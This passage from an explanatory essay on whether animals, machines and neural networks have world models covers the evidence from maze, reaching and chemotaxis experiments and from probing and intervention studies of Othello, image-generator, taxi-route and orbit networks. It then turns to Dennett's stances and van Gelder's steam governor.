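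Other researchers have removed the target. Neuroscience News' *Dragonfly Brains Predict the Path of Their Prey* describes neurons that respond more strongly to a small area just ahead of a moving object. If the object disappears, the area of stronger response spreads forward along the object's earlier path. A reaction to present input does not easily explain this, since the object is gone. But signals that spread from each cell to the next in the direction of travel would be enough to produce it, and such a mechanism can only continue a path that has already begun.

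People chasing an opponent sometimes do more than assume the opponent will continue on the same path. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* analyses chases in which pursuers sometimes changed direction before they could have perceived a turn by the opponent, and sometimes when no turn followed. These mistaken changes are the most informative, because there was no turn to react to. They could come from a model of the opponent or from a learned habit of cutting to one side in a certain position. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving the opponent a new aim, such as a different exit, and checking whether the pursuer's guesses changed before any practice with the new aim.

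### Short cuts and detours

In the 1940s many psychologists thought that a rat in a maze learned only which turn to make at each point. Edward Tolman thought that rats also learned where places lie in relation to one another, and called this knowledge a cognitive map. A rat with such a map should be able to take a shortcut it has never used.

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviews the best-known test, which Tolman and two colleagues published in 1946. Tolman's team trained 56 female rats to cross a round table and follow a winding raised path to food. A lamp near the food was the only light in the room. After each rat had made five trips, the experimenters blocked the old path and added 18 new ones that fanned out from the table. Path 6 led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) ran to the end of Path 6, and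 nine took the next most popular path. The experimenters counted only 12 of the 18 paths, so if the rats had chosen at random, about four would have taken each.

Most experiments have not reproduced the result. Duvelle and Grieves found 13 published studies, including the original, which together describe 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects took the short cut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred paths next to the original one, and in 26% they had no preference.

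A rat can prefer neighbouring paths without having a map. If it has learned to leave the table in one direction and finds that direction blocked, it may take the closest alternative. The original short cut also has a simpler explanation, since a rat running towards the lamp would have chosen Path 6 too. Later experiments rarely found rats following the light, but people did so in virtual versions of the maze. Duvelle and Grieves describe two of these virtual studies that attributed the apparent short cuts to a visible cue. One of them, *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, moved the light between training and test in one condition.

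The scoring may also have helped produce the result. The six paths that Tolman's team left out of the count pointed away from the food, and if a rat chose one of them, the team counted its next choice instead. The rats took an average of three and a half minutes to choose, and each explored several paths first. No single oddity explains why others failed to repeat the result, and some of the later studies copied the original closely.

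Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze by itself is a poor demonstration of map-based navigation. That removes a famous piece of evidence that rats have maps, but the failures are not strong evidence that they don't. A rat might have a map and still prefer a familiar direction, and after only five trips its map might be too vague to pick out one path among 18.

Feedback rules can also reproduce detours. In *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2022) placed a large object in the way of hunting robber flies, and many flies went round it and still reached the target. The researchers reproduced these flights by adding a second feedback rule to proportional navigation. Under this rule, the faster the image of the obstacle expands, the harder the fly turns away. Neither rule contains the route round the obstacle, much as Brooks's robot Allen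 had no plan for getting round a person.

A harder test places the barrier on a stretch that two familiar routes share. Suppose a rat knows a short, a medium and a long route to food, and the short and medium ones join before the end. If it meets a barrier beyond the join, it should skip the medium route and take the long one. Tolman's group also used a maze of this kind, and took the rats' success as a sign of insight. The Q-learning robot described earlier would try the medium route first, because its stored value for that route would not yet have changed. A rat that skips the medium route may have a transition model of how the routes connect, though it need not know distances or directions. Alternatively, it may be able to see the barrier from the junction, or may have learned in training to take the long route whenever it has to turn back.

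### Reaching against an unfamiliar force

Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi published the standard experiment on arm movements in 1994. A person holds the handle of a robot arm and moves it to a target. The robot then starts to push the hand sideways, with a force that grows with the hand's speed. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* describes a typical version, in which each reach covers 10 centimetres in half a second. The average speed is 0.2 metres per second, so if the robot pushes with 15 newtons for each metre per second, the average force is three newtons.

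At first the push bends the hand's path into a hook. *The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory* reports that the path becomes nearly straight again over about 250 reaches. People could achieve this by stiffening the arm, which would resist a push from any side. To rule this out, experimenters switch the force off without warning. A stiff arm would then move straight, but the hand swings out to the opposite side. This after-effect means that the person was already pushing to counter the force they expected.

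Levy, Pressman and colleagues (2010) made the test more precise in *Adaptation to Delayed Force Perturbations in Reaching Movements*. For one group the force depended on the hand's current speed, and for another it depended on the hand's speed 50 milliseconds earlier. When the force was absent, the sideways swing came later in the second group. The after-effect therefore reflects the expected timing of the force as well as its direction. People can also learn such forces without seeing their hands, according to *Visual Feedback Is Not Necessary for the Learning of Novel Dynamics*.

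So people must store something about the force, but not necessarily a rule for predicting it. They could learn a corrected set of muscle commands and repeat it. *Changes in muscle coordination patterns induced by exposure to a viscous force* offers some support for this, because participants kept the same muscle patterns after the force had gone. But someone who predicted the force would also keep those patterns on the first reach after it was removed without warning, so the finding fits both explanations.

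In *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022) propose that people behave as if they were aiming at a shifted target. If the robot pushes the hand to the right, aiming to the left brings it back towards a straight line. They tested computer models in which people instead learn new commands for the same target. In those models, the first disturbed path and the later after-effect should be mirror images, but in their experiment the resemblance was much weaker or absent.

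Testing people on faster reaches than any they practiced would help show how far the learning extends. A person who has learned how force depends on speed should be able to compensate in these reaches, while a person who has stored one set of commands should not. Even success would show only that the person has an inverse model, which gives the command for a wanted movement, and not that they can use their knowledge of the force to predict what would happen if they reached differently.

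Another argument that reaching involves prediction is that signals take time to travel from the eye or the hand to the brain and back, and a controller that acts on old information can overshoot. Bingham (2021), in *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, replies with controllers that remain stable despite this delay without an internal model. These controllers use the time left before the hand arrives instead of its distance from the target. They don't explain the after-effects, though, because those depend on what a person has learned about a particular force.

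### Bacteria that remember one number

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a much clearer case of success without a transition model. It swims in a nearly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off in an almost random new direction. This lets it move towards sugars and other useful chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Its body is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, too short to compare concentrations at its two ends reliably while it swims, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago.

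The memory is chemical. Enzymes slowly add or remove small molecular tags, called methyl groups, on the cell's receptors, so the number of tags follows the concentration with a delay. When the current concentration is higher than the level the tags reflect, the bacterium tumbles less often and keeps going.

Suppose a bacterium swims at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last two seconds on average when the concentration is rising and one second when it is falling. An average run up the gradient covers 40 micrometres and an average run down covers 20. One of each takes the bacterium 20 micrometres closer to the source in three seconds, even though it cannot choose its direction.

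An experimenter can expose the bacteria's method by suddenly raising the concentration by the same amount everywhere. There is no gradient to climb, but for a while the bacteria tumble less, as they would on the way up one. Once the tags have adjusted to the new concentration, the bacteria tumble at their usual rate again.

The number of tags is a state estimate, a slightly out-of-date record of one concentration, so the bacterium has a model under the information definition. But it cannot predict the result of a run or a tumble, and it cannot compare two directions before it moves. If a richer patch lies beyond a stretch with less sugar, the rule makes the bacterium less likely to cross, because it tumbles sooner whenever it starts to leave its current patch.

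## What is found inside trained networks

Researchers can change one chosen quantity inside an artificial neural network and leave the rest alone, which biologists can rarely do in a rat or a dragonfly. The network's inner state at any moment is a list of numbers that researchers can read and overwrite. Finding out what the numbers correspond to is harder, because the network's rules come from training rather than a programmer. Training adjusts millions of connection strengths until the outputs are good, but it doesn't label what the numbers represent.

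### Reading a network's activity and then changing it

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activity. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from that activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one layer of a robot's vision network produces only two numbers, a and b, and a researcher finds over thousands of images that 2a − b gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. When a is 1.5 and b is 1, the probe's estimate is two metres.

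An accurate probe shows that the activity and the distance share information, so the network has a model under the information definition. But the probe may have done much of the computation itself. In a board game, for example, the list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from any network that merely passed the moves along. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by training the same probe on an untrained network with random connection strengths. If the probe is almost as accurate on the untrained network, little of its accuracy is due to what the trained network learned.

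A probe can be accurate and simple even if the network doesn't use the information it reads. Researchers test for use by intervening, which means changing the activity so that the probe gives a different reading and checking whether the network's behaviour changes to match. In the robot's network, raising a by 0.4 and lowering b by 0.2 changes the reading from two metres to three. If the robot then brakes as it would for an obstacle three metres away, its network is using that activity as a record of distance. If it brakes as before, the information is present but unused, like the information in a tree's rings. Swapping the stored positions in Robot B's layout would be the same kind of intervention.

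### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known study of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can alter many squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million games of Othello made of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and learned to predict the next one. It was given no description of the board, the two colours or the rules. After training, it predicted an illegal move only once in 10,000 predictions. It could not have done this by memorising games, because a second network, trained with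 all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves left out, did almost as well, with two errors in 10,000.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong when reading from the network's best layer. The same kind of probe still got 25% wrong on the untrained network, so the extra layer doesn't explain the result.

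For the intervention, they changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors every illegal move the network predicted and every legal move it missed. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. The network's training included no game that led to such a board, so it must have been computing legal moves from its record of the discs.

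The linear probes had failed because the researchers used them to detect whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe identified this with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for colour.

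The choice of question matters so much because a linear probe may be able to read two facts and still be unable to combine them. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Given m and t, a linear probe computes a score um + vt + w, with fixed weights, and classifies the disc as black when the score is positive. To be right every time, it needs u + v + w and −u − v + w to be positive for black discs, so w must be positive. It also needs u − v + w and −u + v + w to be negative for white discs, so w must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, even though the network has all the information. When a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form the researcher did not think of.

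Asking whether a disc was the player's own or the opponent's also made the intervention much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity so that it represented an opponent's disc as the player's own. The network then made 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

All this is good evidence that the network estimates the state of the board and uses that estimate, but weaker evidence that it has a transition model. A linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped, which is the difference between one board and the next. But the network has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot be updating the board move by move from the start of the game.

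The network seems to use both a model of the board and some rules of thumb. In the second half of a game, it often settles on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board can be read. A shortcut might be enough by then, because most squares are full and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. Yet changing the network's internal board still changes its predictions late in the game, with only 0.11 errors.

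### Depth inside an image generator

Robot B computes a three-dimensional layout because its designer programmed it to. It would be more surprising to find a representation of depth in a network that had learned only from flat pictures, without any mention of distance. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) looked for one in an early version of Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step.

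The researchers generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617, discarding others such as distorted images and flat comic art. A generated picture shows no real place, so its objects have no true distances. For depth, the researchers used estimates from another network, MiDaS, which judges relative depth from a single picture. They also used a program that outlines the main object. They then trained linear probes on 246 of the pictures and tested them on the other 371.

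The probe for the main object had an average Dice coefficient of 0.85. This coefficient measures overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so the score would be 0.85 if the probe and the outlining program each marked 100 pixels and agreed on 85. An untrained network gave at most 0.30. For depth, the typical error was 0.47 in the units MiDaS uses, compared with 0.95 or more for an untrained network.

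The depth also appears early. After five of the 15 steps, the probe's error was down to 0.53, when a person would have seen almost nothing but noise in the picture. MiDaS itself could not find the depth in the unfinished picture until the 11th step. The generator's activity therefore encoded the layout of the scene before the picture showed it.

To test whether the generator used this layout, Chen and colleagues kept the description and the starting noise the same and changed only the activity. They shifted the outline of the main object by about a fifth of the picture's width and height, then altered the activity in the first five steps until the probe's output showed the object in its new place. The overlap between the objects in the finished pictures and the shifted outlines was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. Shifting the depth map had a similar effect, reducing the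 mismatch from 1.02 to 0.63. For a few other pictures, they added a second, more distant object to the depth map, and the generator drew another object there, sometimes blurred or smaller.

An overlap of 0.69 is well short of 1, and all the measurements rely on another network's estimates of depth. But random connections cannot explain the result, and neither can a record that has no effect on what the generator draws. Many parts of the activity match many parts of the scene, and the generator draws according to them, so the activity satisfies both the structural definition and the condition of use.

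The generator's layout has the same limits as Robot B's. It gives the relative distance of what is visible from one viewpoint, much like Marr's 2½-D sketch. The experiments do not show that it includes the backs of objects, or that the generator could work out what the scene would look like from one step to the left. Chen and colleagues produced a sequence of a motorbike driving across a street, but they moved the motorbike's outline themselves for each picture. Robot B can be wrong about a real room, whereas the generator's layout does not describe a real place. The generator is therefore better evidence that a network can learn to use depth without being taught than that a network can estimate where things are.

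### A street map that looked incoherent

A network can pass ordinary tests and still be very unreliable outside them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, point out that predicting legal moves can be far too easy a test. Suppose players drop discs into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but over 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full.

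Researchers trained transformers on taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random wandering. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Linear probes could identify the taxi's current intersection from the networks' activations in 91% to 99% of cases.

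The researchers then used a stricter test, which they call compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations are possible, so the network should treat the two routes alike. A network with a perfect map would score 1. The network trained on random wandering scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

The researchers also tried to draw a map that would explain the networks' directions. For the network trained on random wandering, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors did not seem to be the reason, because when the researchers took directions from the real map and added errors at the network's own rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

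Tests with detours showed why this might matter. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 66% of its rides legally. When they replaced 10%, it completed 6%. The network trained on random wandering still completed 51% when they replaced 75% of its turns.

For two years these results were among the best evidence that networks can perform well without a coherent map. But they came from behaviour alone, and a network with an accurate map could also give strange directions if it failed to track its position. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) therefore probed the network trained on random wandering and found that it contained an accurate map.

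Each intersection has its own pattern of activity, and for 99.6% of them this pattern correctly identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network uses these patterns, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the substituted intersection. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when the researchers used random intersections instead, and never when they left the pattern unchanged.

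The network also represents how streets connect the intersections. The researchers put in the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a legal turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 77% of the streets and was among the top five for 93%. This goes beyond the Othello and depth results because the network has a transition model, which represents where a turn leads, and it learned this only by predicting turns. A separate part of the activity tracks the direction to the destination. When the researchers removed it, the turns stayed legal, but the taxi could seldom reach distant places.

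The failures came mostly from a weak record of the taxi's position. The network has to fit thousands of patterns into a layer of 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation between them lies in only 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. The average angle between an intersection's pattern and the one most similar to it is about 48 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.67. A signal of strength 300 for the true intersection therefore also activates this neighbour at about 200. Random activity of 100 in the neighbour's favour is then enough to confuse the two, or only 50 if the true signal falls to 150.

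The signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1% of situations in training were like this, compared with 5.4% in the test that produced the tangled map. Many confusions between intersections were harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. A network that confuses two such intersections will still output a legal turn, and it can often recover its position from the record of earlier turns.

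When the researchers kept strengthening the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, but 0.69 is still far from 1. The remaining gap could come from position errors that they could not correct this way, or from something else.

Newer networks do better. A narrower network that also learned to predict its own next internal state gave legal directions throughout 97.3% of rides. It completed 78.5% of rides with detours, compared with 63.1% for the original network. Its streets were also easier to read.

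The original verdict may still be right about the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections in them, though the earlier probes achieved 91%, which suggests that some of the information may have a different form. If the map is that poor, a network can find the shortest route across Manhattan nearly every time without a good map, as long as nothing forces it off its route.

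### Orbits with and without forces

The streets of Manhattan give a network only one map to find. With the motion of planets there is a choice. Johannes Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained that path by a force, which for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. Both accounts predict where a planet will be next month, but only Newton's also covers what happens to a rocket or a falling stone.

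Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then gave it a small amount of extra training on a new task, outputting the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network that already used forces should need only a few examples to get the rest right.

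The network predicted forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical one that changed with the sample. For one sample, the formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the planets' true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data.

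This is good evidence that the network does not apply Newton's law to new tasks, but it doesn't show that the network had no model of orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on simpler simulated orbits and compared what the networks learned when given different amounts of the past.

A network that sees only the two latest positions has little choice but to work out something like a force. Over a short time Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

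2 × (present position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (Δt)².

For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, with Δt set to 0.2. If the planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Without the last term, the formula would give (1.020, 0.199), and the planet would drift away from the sun.

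A network given 100 positions instead appears to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. In the networks given two positions, linear probes accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force but only about 90% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse. In the networks given 100, they accounted for about 90% for the force and 99.8% for the ellipse. Networks given more past positions also predicted better over long periods, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

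Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so the results show what information the networks contain more clearly than what they use. Still, the results offer a good explanation of the earlier failure. The 2025 network received hundreds of positions, so it did not need to use forces. It also received positions as 7,000 separate labels for each coordinate, and nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. Linear probes of its labels recovered the coordinates only roughly, accounting for 86% of the variation, though its accurate predictions suggest that it handled positions more precisely somewhere inside.

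Much like Kelvin's tide predictor, an ellipse-fitting network has a model of a motion, which works as long as nothing interferes with that motion. Liu and colleagues argue that a true world model must also capture the mechanism. That is reasonable if the aim is to discover physical laws, but the ellipse is the better model for predicting only where Mars will be, and a test for forces will not detect it.

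### The dispute over language models

Critics such as Gary Marcus say that language models lack robust world models. The strongest experimental support for this view is that networks often fail when a task changes slightly. Vafa and colleagues found another example in Othello. They tested whether networks that had learned the game would, in a new task, treat different move orders alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When they trained one network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one.

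This result and the earlier Othello results could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. A network can use a record of the board to predict moves and still fail to use that record when it learns something else. Similarly, a chess player who can choose a good move at a glance may be unable to say afterwards how many pieces were on the board.

There is less evidence about language models trained on ordinary text. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. If one set of clues puts Ann in seat 1 and Bob in seat 2, and another puts Bob in seat 2 and Cal in seat 3, both sets give the same seating, so a solver should accept the same further clues after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21, and the best score among the eight models was 0.53. These models are all from 2024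 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how language models would do today. The scores are also based only on behaviour, which was misleading in the case of the taxi network.

Critics who say that language models lack *robust* world models are worried about whether those models are reliable, not whether they are complete. The usual reply is that a partial or patchy model is still a model. Zhu says that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose, as a weather model does. This is right, but it doesn't address reliability. A street map that leaves out the alleys is partial, and a driver can still rely on the streets it shows. The taxi network had nearly the whole map, yet it gave directions through walls when it lost track of its location. The critics could therefore accept everything that probes have found and still doubt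 that the models are reliable.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest replacing the question of whether a network has a world model with separate questions about what it represents, how it keeps track of its situation and how it chooses what to do. A network can have some of these abilities without the others. During training, one of their networks developed a compass and learned the legal turns before it could locate itself precisely. They also cite 2026 work by Michael Lepori and colleagues, who found that language models can form a representation from the text they are given and then fail to use it.

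Richens and colleagues are also concerned that probes often show representations of a state but not of how states change. The Othello board and the depth inside the image generator are examples, since in both cases the network uses an estimate of a state. The work on the taxi network's streets shows that researchers can also test for representations of change, by setting the state, supplying an action and reading what the network predicts next. But the taxi network had only eight directions and a world that never changed. A language model that plans a repair or a journey would need to predict the results of actions that nobody can list in advance, which makes it much harder to know what to look for.

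## Whether a mechanical description is less useful

Beckmann and colleagues gave two explanations for the taxi network's illegal turns, and both are true. One is that the network had lost track of the taxi's position, which is a model-based description because it explains behaviour by what an inner state represents about the surroundings. The other is that patterns of activity in the network overlapped, which is a mechanical description because it refers only to parts and causes.

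The mechanical account of Robot B describes how numbers from the camera become numbers for the wheels, and it leaves out no cause. So nobody can defend the claim that Robot B has a model by showing that this account is false. But the mechanical description and the description in terms of a model may still differ in how useful they are for predicting or explaining what a system does, repairing it, or designing another one.

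### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed explaining some systems by attributing beliefs to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three strategies for predicting behaviour, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting that a pot left on the stove will burn. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But such predictions are reliable only while the clock works as designed. Predicting what it will do after someone pumps it full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

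The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, one predicts that a chess computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett applies the strategy very widely. A thermostat switches off the boiler when it "comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature", and an electrician told Dennett that lightning looks for the best path to the ground but is sometimes tricked into taking a worse one.

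The mechanical descriptions of thermostats and robots in earlier sections mostly belong to the design stance, since they refer to sensors and rules rather than atoms. A model-based description is close to the part of the intentional stance that attributes beliefs. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense, whatever it has inside.

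### Cheap predictions in the Game of Life

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are more than a convenient fiction. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list. His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots, which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. Suppose the dots form regular stripes, except for nine that have the wrong colour. One can then describe the stripes briefly and list the exceptions in 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900. If a random half of the dots had the wrong colour, mentioning the stripes would not shorten the description.

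His main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell follows one rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

- with exactly two, the cell stays as it is
- with exactly three, it is on at the next tick
- with any other number, it is off at the next tick.

This rule predicts everything that will ever happen on the grid. Some groups of cells also behave like objects. A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, reappears in its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. Suppose someone wants to know where a glider will be after 400 ticks. The glider and the cells around it fit into a square of 25 cells, so applying the rule means counting neighbours 25 × 400 = 10,000 times. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders divides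 400 by four and gets 100 cells along the diagonal. This takes far less calculation, but it is riskier because it assumes that nothing gets in the way. Another kind of object, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks.

Mathematicians have shown that gliders, eaters and similar objects could form a working computer. One that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells. If such a computer were playing chess, an observer who knew this could predict its next output by looking for a good move, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could still fail if the program played badly or stray cells broke the computer.

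When predictions conflict, Dennett ranks the physical stance above the design stance and the design stance above the intentional stance, but the more accurate stances take more work. He imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors. Both can get rich, and Jones may make more money because he has time for more bets. Engineers likewise accept some error to save work when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

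### Whether the pattern depends on the observer

Martians who were good enough at physics could predict every human movement from the particles involved, so they would not need the intentional stance. *The intentional stance*, a university course page, gives the example of Martians who predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance without thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. This seems to imply that people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who can't do the physics. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* attributes this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick. The objection applies equally to Robot C, since a fast enough computer could predict the robot's behavior without treating it as having a model.

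Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Whether a shorter description exists is a fact about the data, regardless of whether anyone has found or needs one. He adds that creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that people cannot, and that these patterns "would be there all along".

This is a good answer to the charge that observers invent the pattern, but it does not settle which pattern to choose when there are several. Dennett accepts that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person, both predict her well over the years, and still disagree about some important things she will do. He thinks that then there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs are hers, and the choice of pattern "would indeed be up to the observer".

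Examining a machine's internal workings can sometimes narrow the choice of description. When researchers changed the Othello network's record of one disc, its moves changed to match. This gave them a reason to attribute the record to the network, whether or not that description was convenient. Dennett's test for beliefs does not require an inner record like this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that we can predict people's behavior well by attributing beliefs to them because beliefs are structures in the brain. Dennett replies that many small causes can add up to an orderly pattern. For example, birds' wings fit the principles of aerodynamics although birds contain no statement of those principles.

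If Dennett is right, being able to predict a system's behaviour accurately and with little effort shows that the behaviour has a pattern, but not that the system contains a model. Viewers who thought Kennaway's walker had planned its route had found a real regularity but were wrong about its cause. Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can attribute beliefs to every good regulator, so being able to do so means little unless the attribution also saves the observer some work.

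### The steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that describing a system in terms of representations is sometimes no more useful than describing its mechanism. His example was James Watt's 18th-century governor, which keeps the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

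Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* describes how van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one for the same engine. The computational governor would measure the engine's speed, compare it with a target, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously.

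Two equations are enough to describe how they do so. If the arms are light, have length l and hinge at the centre of the spindle, the angle θ between each arm and the vertical follows

d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

where ω is the speed of the spindle, g is gravity and r depends on the friction in the hinges. The first term on the right is the effect of the rotation, which lifts the arms. Gravity pulls them down and friction slows them. A second equation gives the change in the engine's speed, which depends on its load and on the valve, and therefore on θ. At a steady speed, the first equation reduces to

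cos θ = g/(lω²).

Half-metre arms settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it makes 60.

The equations also predict the governor's defects. A heavier load requires more steam, so the arms must hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs more slowly. The governor therefore cannot hold exactly the same speed under every load. The arms also have inertia, so with too little friction they overshoot, and the engine may keep speeding up and slowing down instead of settling. Someone who knows only that the angle of the arms "represents" the speed could not predict either problem.

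Van Gelder thought it misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He argued that such a description should have some "explanatory utility", and pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations.

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that an explanation can rely on a representation without using the word. He divides the engine into three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and load determine the speed of the flywheel, the flywheel's rotation determines the angle of the governor's arms, and the linkage turns that angle into a valve opening. The valve responds only to the arms, so their angle has to stand in for the flywheel's speed. Bechtel thinks nobody can understand why the governor works without seeing this.

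Bechtel's general view is that a state represents something if another process uses it for the information it carries, and if this use explains why the state is there. This excludes a joke "weather rock" that Müller describes, which hangs from a tree beside a sign saying that if the rock is wet, it is raining. The rock carries information about rain, but that is not why it gets wet. The condition also allows a representation to be wrong. Bechtel follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a radiation alarm represents radiation even if it has only ever given false alarms. Similarly, if the governor's hinges rust and the arms stick at 44 degrees, the valve will stay as far open as it should be at 50 turns a minute, even if the spindle is making 60.

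*Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a post on a psychology blog that had long supported van Gelder, concedes that Bechtel's reply may be right on one point. Bechtel's description also covers cases that van Gelder's equations don't. If an engineer replaced the arms with an electronic speedometer and a motor, the equation for θ would no longer apply, but something would still stand in for the speed and control the valve. But an engineer choosing the length of the arms needs the equations.

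Baltieri and two colleagues (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, even describe the governor as making predictions. They use active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring its sensations closer to what it predicts. But they recommend the framework as a mathematical tool, and their title places the predictions in the observer.

### What the word "representation" has to add

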